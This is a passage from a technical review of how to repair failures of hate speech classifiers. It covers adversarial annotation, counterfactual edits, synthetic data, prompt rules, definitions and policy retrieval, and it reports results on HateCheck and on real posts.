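Larger models may have these problems too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three versions of the language model Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three picked up accidental patterns from that data, such as giving short replies in Malay and Indonesian, although the smallest did so most consistently. The order of training also matters for language models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a behaviour taught earlier. A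 developer who fixes a classifier by training it on test cases and then updates it only on new posts might therefore lose the fix.

Nobody appears to have repeated BELUGA's mixed training with HateCheck. Luz de Araujo and Roth returned to hate speech and the *G* score later in 2023, but in *Functionality learning through specification instructions* they put the rules in a prompt and did no further training. The closest experiments mixed ordinary posts with new examples and kept HateCheck for testing. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) describes hate speech models trained on roughly equal numbers of original and edited posts. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), adding German examples collected to expose a classifier's mistakes improved its results on counter speech, harmless mentions of protected groups and abuse of unprotected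 targets.

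## Training on new examples aimed at known failures

Developers can collect new posts that resemble a classifier's failures, train on those, and keep the test suite for testing. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) raised a classifier's accuracy on HateCheck from 60% to 95% by retraining it on posts that annotators had written to fool it. A follow-up project greatly improved detection of hate expressed with emoji, with almost no loss of performance on plain text. There is less evidence from ordinary posts, and the results are more mixed. One experiment found more false alarms on harmless posts that mention protected groups.

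### Writing posts to fool the model

Vidgen and colleagues started with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 11 existing English datasets, including the Davidson and Founta tweets. The 11 datasets held 468,928 posts, of which 22% were hateful or toxic. Annotators tried to write new posts that the model would mislabel, typing them into a website that immediately showed how the model classified each one. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled disputes. After about 10,000 entries, the researchers retrained the model on the old and new data, and the annotators tried to fool the new version.

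Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. Their instructions changed each time:

- round 1: write anything that fools the model
- round 2: use a list of 22 strategies, such as rhetorical questions, spaces between letters and counter speech
- round 3: take inspiration from real hateful content online, but alter it substantially
- round 4: do the same for one assigned group, and also look for difficult harmless posts about that group.

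From round 2 onwards, half the entries were copies of posts that annotators had edited just enough to reverse the label. They might replace the group with "the local council", turn hostility into praise, or negate the attack. The pairs resemble the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues had kept out of training, but here most of the pairs went into the training data.

In round 2, some annotators resorted to templates such as "[IDENTITY] are [negative attribute]". The researchers banned these because a model can classify them all with one simple rule. Scores also dropped substantially on posts by annotators whose writing was not in the training data, so even human-written posts contain personal habits that a model can rely on. The researchers therefore took about half of each final test set from these annotators.

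The table shows how the model changed. The HateCheck figure after round 1 is calculated from the separate results for hateful and non-hateful cases. The researchers published the round 2 figure only in a chart.

| Model | HateCheck accuracy (%) | Macro F1, round 1 posts | Macro F1, round 2 posts | Macro F1, round 3 posts | Macro F1, round 4 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 60 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
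| After round 1 | about 84 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| After round 2 | chart only | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| After round 3 | 95 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the round 1 posts helped the model handle similar posts, but not the ones annotators wrote in rounds 3 and 4. On HateCheck, the model labelled 91% of hateful cases correctly but only 67% of non-hateful ones, which was worse than before. It had become much more likely to flag text as hateful, perhaps because 65% of the round 1 posts were hateful and none had an edited counterpart.

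Training on round 2 raised macro F1 by about 14 points on posts from both later rounds, which were written after that training. This is good evidence that the fix carried over to new posts, although they all came from the same project. After round 3, the model correctly labelled 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 93% of its non-hateful ones, so flagging more or fewer cases overall can't explain the improvement.

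Annotators also fooled the model less often, with 54.7% of their entries in round 1 and 27.7% in round 4, even though they had more practice by then. Implicit abuse still fooled the model 44.5% of the time in round 4, compared with 18.3% for threats.

### How close the posts were to HateCheck

Two of the four researchers, Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem, also helped create HateCheck. The round 2 strategies include many of the behaviours that HateCheck tests, such as counter speech, negation, harmless swearing, insults to individuals, hostility towards objects, and digits in place of letters. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck may therefore not be a truly independent test. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, they found 21 entries that were identical to HateCheck cases, or 0.05% of the data, but such a search misses sentences with slightly different wording.

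The researchers repeated each round 2 post 100 times in the training data, because this worked best on posts set aside for choosing settings. As a result, about 8,000 posts made up roughly 60% of the examples used to train the last two models in the table. The training data covered many of HateCheck's functionalities but did not include its sentences.

Vidgen and colleagues did not test their models on ordinary posts, but *PersonaHate* reports how the published model did on three sets of them. Its F1 score was 72.4 on HateXplain, 82.3 on the Davidson tweets and 66.7 on a collection from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. A similar model fine-tuned on 13 existing hate speech datasets scored 71.7, 90.8 and 68.8 on the same sets. In this comparison, training on posts written to fool a classifier gave no clear advantage on ordinary posts.

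That comparison is imperfect because the Davidson tweets were among Vidgen's starting datasets, and the other model may also have trained on some of the test collections. The test also left out offensive posts that aren't hateful, which are often the hardest to classify. But its result is consistent with results on random tweets in *HateDay*, where models trained on this kind of data still generalised poorly, as Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) note in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*.

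### Hate expressed with emoji

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Hatemoji*, applied the same method to the narrower problem of hate expressed with emoji. They first built HatemojiCheck, a test suite of 3,930 cases covering seven functionalities. In some cases an emoji replaces a threatening verb or the name of a group. In others, an angry emoji turns a neutral statement about a group into a hateful one.

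The suite uses templates, as HateCheck does, but adds harmless counterparts and versions without emoji for each functionality. If a model catches a threat written in words but misses the same threat written with a knife emoji, the emoji is the likely cause.

Ten annotators then wrote training posts in three weekly rounds, trying to fool a model already trained on the data from all four rounds of the earlier project. Every post had to contain an emoji. After each round, Kirk and colleagues retrained the model on the new posts and all the earlier data. The resulting dataset, HatemojiBuild, has 5,912 entries, made up of the original posts and an edited copy of each. Half of the entries are hateful.

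| Accuracy (%) | Perspective | Before emoji training | After emoji round 1 | After emoji round 2 | After emoji round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatemojiCheck, hateful cases | 70.6 | 77.0 | 90.5 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| HatemojiCheck, non-hateful cases | 65.3 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 82.0 |
| Held-out emoji posts | 50.8 | 58.5 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 74.4 |
| Held-out text posts from the earlier project | 67.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
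| HateCheck | 76.5 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 96.6 |

Accuracy on text barely changed. The researchers chose between versions of the model by their accuracy on the held-out test sets, so those scores may be slightly too high, but they did not use HateCheck to choose. As in the BELUGA experiments, keeping the older data in the training mixture probably preserved what the model had already learned.

Nearly all the improvement came from the first round, which supplied about 1,600 training posts. Accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on hate in which an emoji replaces the group name, and from 3% to between 70% and 79% on hate in which emoji replace two parts of the sentence.

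The versions of the model from the first two emoji rounds got more than 95% of HateCheck right, and HateCheck includes neutral mentions of groups. Yet they correctly labelled only 45% and 43% of emoji-free sentences such as "My new manager is [IDENTITY]". They may have learned to recognise the kinds of neutral sentence that HateCheck contains without learning that neutral mentions are harmless in general.

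The model also wrongly flagged harmless statements, such as "I hate dogs", when an emoji or digit replaced a letter. It flagged a third of these altered statements before the emoji training and did no better after the second round of that training. HateCheck could not have revealed this problem because it has no harmless misspelled cases.

One research team designed both the suite and the training data, but different people wrote them. Hannah Rose Kirk wrote the test cases, and none of the annotators who checked them worked on the training posts. But the favourite tricks of the annotators who wrote the first round of training posts included replacing group names and disguising letters in slurs, both of which HatemojiCheck tests. The gains therefore show that the model learned to recognise familiar tricks in new sentences, but they are little evidence of how it would handle new tricks. The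 team studied 3,295 real tweets when designing the suite but did not test the models on any.

### Edits that reverse the label

Both projects added edited pairs along with many other new posts, so we can't tell from their results how much the pairs contributed. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* tests the edits more directly. Counterfactually augmented data is training data that includes posts minimally edited to reverse their labels.

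The researchers trained BERT either on original posts alone or on a mixture of original and edited posts. Edited posts made up about half of the mixture for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The hate speech data came from Vidgen's project and the sexism data from another project. The researchers measured false alarms on HateCheck and on ordinary tweets that contain identity terms or, for sexism, gendered words. The balanced accuracy in the last column is calculated from the two error rates.

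| Test | Harmless text wrongly flagged (%) | Hateful or sexist text missed (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 | 70.5 → 89.5 |
| Hate speech, ordinary tweets | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 | 60 → 66.5 |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 | 55.5 → 55 |
| Sexism, ordinary tweets | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 | 60 → 65 |

After training on the edited posts, the hate speech model raised far fewer false alarms on HateCheck but more on ordinary tweets. Its balanced accuracy rose by 19 points on HateCheck and by 6.5 points on ordinary tweets. A developer who looked only at HateCheck would have overestimated the improvement and expected false alarms to fall on ordinary tweets too. For sexism, training on the edits replaced one kind of error with another on HateCheck. On ordinary tweets, it brought a modest gain but more than doubled the number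 of false alarms.

The results depended on the type of edit. The researchers trained more models on data in which 20% of the posts were edited. The edits were either all changes to identity or gendered words, all changes such as adding a negation, or an equal mix of the two. For both hate speech and sexism, BERT had the most false alarms on HateCheck when the edits changed only identity or gendered words. For hate speech, the mix reduced false alarms without lowering macro F1.

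This is probably because when an annotator replaces "[IDENTITY]" with "the local council", the group name appears only in the hateful version. This correctly teaches the model that the target matters, but it also strengthens the link between group names and hate, so the model may flag a harmless post that mentions a group. If the annotator instead changes "hate" to "love", the group name appears in both versions and can't determine the label.

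About 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words like these, which may be why BERT stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore [IDENTITY]". The sexism data had a further weakness because its edits only turned sexist posts into non-sexist ones, never the reverse.

The team did not help create HateCheck, but the overlap between HateCheck and Vidgen's posts is a concern here too. The overlap can't fully explain the difference between the two hate speech models, since both trained on posts from that project. But the edits could still have improved results on HateCheck in particular, because its harmless cases were written in much the same way.

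### Human and machine edits

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models could do the editing more cheaply. They fine-tuned RoBERTa models on equal amounts of data, using edits by people, ChatGPT or two weaker systems. They tested the hate speech models on HateCheck and four other datasets, including posts from Reddit and Gab.

Models trained with human edits did better than models trained only on original posts on nearly all of these datasets, but they did worse on posts from the original collection. For hate speech, human edits gave the best average result, with ChatGPT's edits close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits was best. These results are stronger evidence of benefits beyond a test suite than either of Vidgen's projects provides.

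The machine edits often failed to reverse the label. One system changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and still sexist. The researchers gave every machine edit the opposite label anyway, to see what would happen without human checks. Earlier teams had checked the human edits and removed invalid ones, so human edits may have worked better because fewer had wrong labels, not because people write more varied or realistic text. The gap may also have narrowed since 2023, because language models have improved greatly.

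### Synthetic posts for counter speech and reclaimed slurs

Calabrese and colleagues used synthetic posts to break the link between hostile phrases and particular groups. People compare immigrants to parasites more often than they compare women to them, so a model may recognise the comparison as dehumanising only when it targets immigrants. The researchers had language models generate roughly 364,000 posts in which each hostile phrase appears equally often with every target and under every label. Some of the non-hateful posts mention an attack in order to reject it, much as counter speech does.

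They replaced 75% of a set of human-written training posts with synthetic ones, keeping the total the same, and fine-tuned two kinds of model. One classifies the whole post. The other marks phrases such as the target, a threat or a rejection of someone else's words, and fixed rules then determine the label from those phrases.

On eight new tests of unfamiliar combinations and phrases, training on the synthetic posts raised every model's overall score by 2.5 to 3.4 points, to between 49.0 and 50.3. The same team and language models produced both the test posts and the training posts. An expert who checked 800 of the test posts found that only about 76% were labelled correctly.

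Neither kind of model improved on counter speech (posts that reject hateful or extremist statements) while keeping its accuracy on human-written posts. The whole-post classifiers improved on two tests made up entirely of counter speech, but their scores on human-written test posts dropped by 12%. The phrase-marking models lost less than 2 points on the human-written posts but got worse on the two counter speech tests. They had become better at spotting hostile phrases in unfamiliar contexts, so they marked more of them, which wrongly triggered the rules for hate.

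*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) warns that protecting counter speech could also let through harmful posts that imitate it. A fair test of such a fix therefore needs both genuine counter speech and hateful posts that quote or criticise someone.

The MultiPRIDE shared task on reclaimed slurs measures performance on real tweets, but *Multilingual HateCheck* has no matching tests to compare the results with. In the task, described in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), research teams classify tweets containing LGBTQ+ terms by whether the writer uses the term in a reclaimed way. Only 207 of the 1,086 Italian tweets and 133 of the 876 Spanish ones contain a reclaimed use. In *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues tripled their training data by having GPT-4o-mini translate tweets into another language and back. This varies the wording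 but adds no new situations in which people reclaim a slur.

### How much variety matters

Training on varied human-written posts could plausibly help a model generalise better than training on templates, which it can classify correctly with a few simple rules. In Vidgen's method, if a model learns a crude rule, annotators can discover it and write posts where it fails. Many of the same words also appear under both labels in the edited pairs.

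*PersonaHate* offers the most direct evidence on variety, although all its training posts are synthetic. Eight language models wrote the posts in the voices of invented characters, and six classifiers voted on the labels. The table shows the F1 scores *PersonaHate* reports for DeBERTa models trained on different selections of 10,000 posts, averaged over three collections of human-written posts.

| Source of the 10,000 training posts | Average F1 on human-written posts |
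|---|---|
| One language model, five target groups | 67.3 |
| One language model, 34 target groups | 70.1 |
| Eight language models, five target groups | 72.3 |

More varied data worked better than the same amount of less varied data. (These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives larger gains.) However, varied data did not always improve existing classifiers. *PersonaHate* reports gains of 0.5 to 4.3 points for four of them, but these include results on a machine-written benchmark. On the three human-written collections alone, the average changes were +2.0, +0.7, 0.0 and −0.8 points. The model from *Learning from the Worst* was the one with no change, so its whole average gain came from the machine-written benchmark.

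None of these experiments directly compares human-written posts with templates. Vidgen's training data was more varied than the HateCheck cases that Luz de Araujo and Roth used, but it was also far larger, had better balanced labels, and included edited pairs and hundreds of thousands of older posts. Any of these other differences could explain why the model trained on Vidgen's data improved on new posts while the one trained on HateCheck cases got worse on tweets.

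Researchers could isolate the effect of variety by fine-tuning some copies of a classifier on templated examples and others on an equal number of human-written examples of the same functionalities. Both sets would need the same balance of labels, the same share of edited pairs and the same ordinary data mixed in. They would then compare the copies on held-out functionalities and on a random sample of posts from a platform.

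## Writing the expected behaviour into the prompt

Developers can also try to fix a language model's failures without training, by describing the behaviour they want in the prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth turned each of HateCheck's 29 functionalities into a written rule and gave the rules to seven models. The larger models improved, and they did almost as well when the prompt left out the rule for the behaviour under test. Later experiments with definitions, written policies and instructions about counter speech also raised some scores, but often lowered others.

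### HateCheck as a list of rules

One of the two researchers adapted the rules from HateCheck's descriptions of its functionalities. The rule for negated hate reads "non-hate expressed using negated hateful statements should be not hateful". The rule for counter speech that quotes hate reads "denouncements of hate that quote it should be not hateful". The researchers call such rules specification instructions. They placed all 29 in the prompt, before the text to classify. Some prompts also included four labelled tweets as examples, two hateful and two harmless, none of which came from HateCheck.

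The researchers removed some rules from the prompt to test whether the remaining ones helped with behaviours they didn't describe. For the test case "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", one version of the prompt left out only the rule for negated hate, and another left out both rules in the negation class.

The models were typical of 2022 and 2023: five sizes of Google's Flan-T5 (80 million to 11 billion parameters), the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They are much weaker than the models of 2026, which score above 95% on HateCheck without any rules.

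The table shows results for six of the models when prompted with worked examples. Each figure is the *G* score, here the harmonic mean of the F1 score on hateful tweets and the average HateCheck pass rate.

| Model | Davidson, no rules | Davidson, all rules | Founta, no rules | Founta, all rules | Founta, relevant rule removed | Founta, relevant class removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
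| Flan-T5-Base | 26.3 | 21.0 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.5 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 21.8 | 21.1 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 21.3 | 21.7 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 24.4 | 29.0 | 44.3 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 38.0 |

Flan-T5-XXL, the largest Flan model, gained the most, while the three smallest gained little or got worse. Many of these scores are very low. A program that flagged everything would score about 19 with the Davidson tweets and 17 with the Founta tweets. With or without rules, Flan-T5-Large and Flan-T5-XL barely beat that score on Davidson.

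### How much the missing rule mattered

Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that overfitting to the covered behaviours is much less of a concern with rules in a prompt than with fine-tuning. The nearly identical scores in the last three columns seem to support this, but the harmonic mean hides changes in the HateCheck results. If a model has an F1 score of 0.17 on tweets, raising its HateCheck pass rate from 80% to 90% increases the combined score only from 0.280 to 0.286.

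For the same reason, the table can't show how much the rules helped on HateCheck. Flan-T5-XXL's gain on Founta, from 44.3 to 51.1, could mean that its HateCheck pass rate rose from about 58% to 90% while its F1 score on tweets stayed at 36%, or equally that the pass rate stayed at 90% while the tweet score rose from 29% to 36%. The researchers published the separate results only as charts without printed values. On average across the four language tasks they studied, the rules improved test suite results for Flan-T5-Base and larger models, but improved results on ordinary data only for Flan-T5-XL and larger models.

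The combined scores do limit how much the missing rules can have mattered. If *s* is the F1 score on tweets and *t* is the average pass rate, the formula for the harmonic mean rearranges to 1/*t* = 2/*G* − 1/*s*. Removing rules for a HateCheck case doesn't change the tweet score, so *s* cancels out when we compare two versions of the prompt. For Flan-T5-XXL on Founta, this gives

1/*t*class removed − 1/*t*all rules = 2/0.5087 − 2/0.5109 ≈ 0.017

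No pass rate can exceed 100%, so this difference corresponds to a drop of less than two percentage points. The Davidson scores support the same conclusion. For ChatGPT, the drop was at most about one point. The gap between covered and held-out behaviours was small, whereas the BERT model trained on HateCheck showed no significant gain on held-out classes.

A small gap still doesn't prove that the models learned a behaviour from rules about other behaviours. The rules overlap, so even without the two rules about threats, the prompt contains 16 others that label some kind of hostility towards a protected group as hateful, and a model hardly needs another rule to recognise a threat. The removed rule may also have had little effect when it was included.

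Another possibility is that the rules make a model flag more of everything, since 18 of the 29 describe hateful text. If the model had been missing a lot of hate, this would raise its pass rates on the hateful tests whichever rule was left out of the prompt. The averages do not show whether the model judged better or became stricter. Separate results for hateful and non-hateful tests would help. So would a control prompt with an equally long list of irrelevant rules, but the experiment did not include one.

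The rules also caused losses on other tasks. With worked examples in the prompt, Flan-T5-XXL's combined score for paraphrase identification fell from 84.7 to 82.3 when the researchers added that task's rules, and ChatGPT's score for sentiment analysis fell from 91.3 to 89.4. No model improved on every task. Luz de Araujo's doctoral thesis, *Specification overfitting in NLP systems* (2025), which covers this and six other papers, concludes that prompt instructions are susceptible to specification overfitting too. The earlier conclusion is therefore best read as a comparison with fine-tuning, not as a claim that prompts are safe.

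### Rules applied in the wrong place

To see how the models used the rules, Luz de Araujo and Roth asked them to list the rules that applied and explain their reasoning before giving a label. This made most results worse. ChatGPT's combined score on Founta fell from 38.1 to 29.3.

ChatGPT's explanations suggest one reason. It labelled "All [IDENTITY] like them are amazing" hateful because it took the word "them" for a slur. On ordinary tweets, it treated a crude joke about someone's aunt as an attack on a protected group, and found a "direct threat" in a tweet that contained none. When it got such tweets wrong, it had usually applied a rule that didn't fit. But the rules also corrected some errors, such as flagging a tweet that swore about homework as hateful.

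The researchers also had ChatGPT write its own rules, giving it each functionality's name and six test cases. They rated 26 of its 29 HateCheck rules correct or acceptable. Of the other three, one labels abuse of an individual as hate speech, whereas HateCheck labels it non-hateful. Even some of the acceptable rules could mislead a model. The rule for counter speech that quotes hate, for example, exempts a denouncement only if it "does not contain the hate speech itself", so it doesn't cover the cases it was written for. A developer who generates rules this way needs to check each one, as with machine-written test cases.

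### Adding a definition of hate speech

A definition is shorter than 29 rules and doesn't depend on HateCheck's list of behaviours. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collects 20 definitions from research papers, social media policies, official documents and chatbots. It breaks them into 14 elements, such as the target of the attack, its possible consequences and the fact that hate can be implicit. It then combines these elements into new definitions with consistent wording, so that differences in a model's results would come from the definitions' content.

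They tested three small language models on HateCheck, on posts from *Learning from the Worst* and on real social media posts from a collection called Measuring Hate Speech. For HateCheck, they used all 3,901 cases its team originally wrote, including those the team later removed. They sampled the other two collections so that 68% of the posts were hateful, the same share as in HateCheck. The table shows macro F1 for HateCheck and the real posts.

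| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3 8B: HateCheck / real posts | Mistral 7B: HateCheck / real posts | Flan-T5-XL: HateCheck / real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 / 75.9 | 78.6 / 79.1 | 72.2 / 74.2 |
| The dataset's own | 76.7 / 74.2 | 75.1 / 77.1 | 76.0 / 74.8 |
| Basic | 80.0 / 70.7 | 78.2 / 75.8 | 74.9 / 74.3 |
| Extended, with protected characteristics, consequences and implicit hate | 76.0 / 71.4 | 81.7 / 78.1 | 75.4 / 74.5 |

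None of the definitions improved Llama's performance on HateCheck or the real posts, and HateCheck's own definition lowered its HateCheck score by eight points. Melis and colleagues suggest that HateCheck may have been in Llama's training data. Another explanation, from their error analysis, is that Llama missed less hate but flagged more harmless text when the prompt included a definition.

With the extended definition, Mistral improved by 3.1 points on HateCheck and 6.1 on the posts from *Learning from the Worst*, but lost 1.1 on the real posts. Flan-T5-XL improved slightly on all three. The best definition for a test suite may therefore fail to improve results on real posts, or make them worse.

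Llama had the best overall HateCheck score of the three models but wrongly flagged 93.75% of counter speech such as "If you say 'I hate [IDENTITY]', then you are a bigot!" More detailed definitions improved its results on ordinary hateful and harmless cases but increased its errors on harmless text that looks hateful.

When the definition in the prompt stated that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, Mistral's error rate on misleading harmless cases fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. But with a definition that included both this exception and a list of protected characteristics, Mistral's macro F1 on HateCheck was 76.0, compared with 78.6 with no definition. Mistral probably missed more hate because it applied the exception too widely.

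Wording alone can change the score. Llama scored 74.2 with the definition supplied with the real posts and 70.7 with the basic one, although both contain the same elements. A gain of two or three points from a new definition could therefore come from its phrasing and disappear when the definition is reworded.

### Looking up a written policy

Platforms' written policies are usually too long to summarise in a sentence. Willats and colleagues built a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation to search such a policy for the passages most relevant to a post and give them to a language model based on Meta's Llama 3.3. The model decides whether the post violates the policy and explains its decision. The system requires no new training, and policy changes take effect immediately.

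The policy did not give the system an advantage on HateCheck's original cases. The system's F1 score for hate was 0.988, compared with 0.996 for OpenAI's moderation service when the researchers counted only the service's hate categories. The system wrongly flagged 43 harmless cases, compared with 23 for OpenAI's service.

The system did better when the researchers changed which groups were protected. They added the three new groups from their modified HateCheck templates (Trump voters, furries and homeless people) to the policy and tested the system on those templates. Its F1 score was 0.972, compared with 0.923 for OpenAI's hate categories. But OpenAI's users can't edit its policy, so the researchers couldn't add the new groups to it. OpenAI's score rose to 0.968 when they counted a flag in any of its categories.

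The researchers then removed the new groups from the policy one at a time, so that abuse against the removed group no longer counted as hateful. The system followed the change in at least 97% of cases about the removed group. However, removing one group also affected results for another that was still protected. The table shows the results for Trump voters.

| Groups protected by the policy | Abuse of Trump voters caught (%) | Harmless text about Trump voters passed (%) |
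|---|---|---|
| All three | 94.1 | 84.9 |
| Furries removed | 86.4 | 75.5 |
| Homeless people removed | 85.0 | 84.9 |

A general change in strictness can't explain the second row, because the system both missed more abuse and raised more false alarms. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy caused this. The result resembles negative transfer in fine-tuning. A platform that edits one line of its policy can't assume that decisions about other groups will stay the same.

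All of these tests used HateCheck's templates, so they don't show how well the system would apply a policy to real posts. The researchers also work for the company that sells the system. They point out that it can't give the right answer if the policy has gaps or the search misses the relevant passage.

### Telling use from mention

Counter speech has been one of the hardest behaviours to repair. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* traces part of the problem to the distinction between use and mention in the philosophy of language. People *use* words when they speak in the ordinary way, and *mention* them when they refer to the words themselves or to what someone else said. Someone who writes "[IDENTITY] are greedy" uses a hateful claim, while someone who replies that the claim "[IDENTITY] are greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes only mentions it.

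The study tested GPT-4 on hateful statements and expert-written replies to them. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies (±5 points). It flagged 28.6% of the few replies that contained quotation marks and 7.2% of the rest.

They then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction between use and mention in the prompt. In one version, they defined the two terms and added that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful. In another, they gave examples of each. In the full version, they did both and asked the model to work step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the hateful language and then labelling it.

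| Prompt for GPT-4 | Counter speech wrongly flagged (%) | Hate caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.9 | 80.0 |
| Definition and instruction | 5.4 | 79.8 |
| Examples | 5.0 | 79.8 |
| Both, step by step | 1.6 | 77.6 |

The full prompt prevented more than four-fifths of GPT-4's false alarms and reduced the share of hate it caught by only 2.4 percentage points. The older GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern. On misinformation, however, the equivalent prompt made GPT-3.5 far too lenient. Its false alarms on replies that correct false claims fell from 22% to about 6%, but the share of misinformation it caught also fell, from 86% to about 63%. Whether the reduction in false alarms justifies the missed content can therefore depend on the model and the task.

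It is less clear whether the prompt worked by teaching the distinction. If confusion between use and mention causes the false alarms, a model should wrongly flag replies more often when it mistakes a mention for a use. An older version of GPT-3.5 did so, flagging 53.1% of those replies and 10.3% of the others. GPT-4 flagged 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A model could also do well on the test by treating any text that refers to another statement as harmless. Two annotators checked a sample of the texts and found that all of the replies mentioned someone else's words and none of the harmful posts did. This rule would fail on a post that quotes a hateful claim to agree with it, but the test had few such posts, if any.

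The researchers didn't run their prompts on HateCheck, so their figures can't be compared with HateCheck pass rates. HateCheck's counter speech cases are short denunciations, many with the hateful phrase in quotation marks, while the experts' replies often argue against a claim at length.

### Prompts compared with training

BERT lost some of its ability to classify tweets because training on HateCheck changed its weights. Adding rules to a prompt doesn't change the weights, so a developer who finds that a rule causes errors can delete it and restore the old behaviour. The developer also doesn't need training examples or access to the model's weights.

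The model never sees the test cases, so it can't learn accidental features of them, such as the link between spaced-out letters and hate in HateCheck. But if developers take their rules from HateCheck's list of functionalities, they give the model the test's labelling scheme. HateCheck then mostly measures how well the model follows that scheme, and the developers need other data to find out whether the rules help with real posts.

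Rules in the prompt are most useful when a model and a test disagree about what counts as hate speech, such as whether abuse of individuals qualifies. They are less reliable when a model applies its own standards inconsistently. Wang and Song found that Hy4 still treated some hostility towards women as personal dislike even when the prompt listed sex as a protected characteristic.

Prompts take little effort to write, but they make every decision more expensive. The rules that Luz de Araujo and Roth wrote average about ten words, so a list of 29 adds around 290 words to each request, more than 30 times the length of an average HateCheck case. The rules ChatGPT wrote are nearly four times as long. Longer prompts were not noticeably less accurate, but a platform that classifies millions of posts a day would pay for the extra text every time. Step-by-step reasoning and policy searches add more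 cost and delay. Fine-tuning costs more at the start, but it can teach the desired behaviour to a small classifier that needs no instructions.

Small models are also the least able to follow a long list of rules. Flan-T5-Small, the closest of the Flan models in size to the BERT classifiers, scored zero with or without rules. Flan-T5-Base, about three times as large, lost more than five points on the Davidson measure when the researchers added rules. For classifiers this small, better training data is still the more promising fix. With a larger model, a developer can try a new rule within minutes, but then has to rerun the tests for every other behaviour and protected group, along with a sample of ordinary posts.
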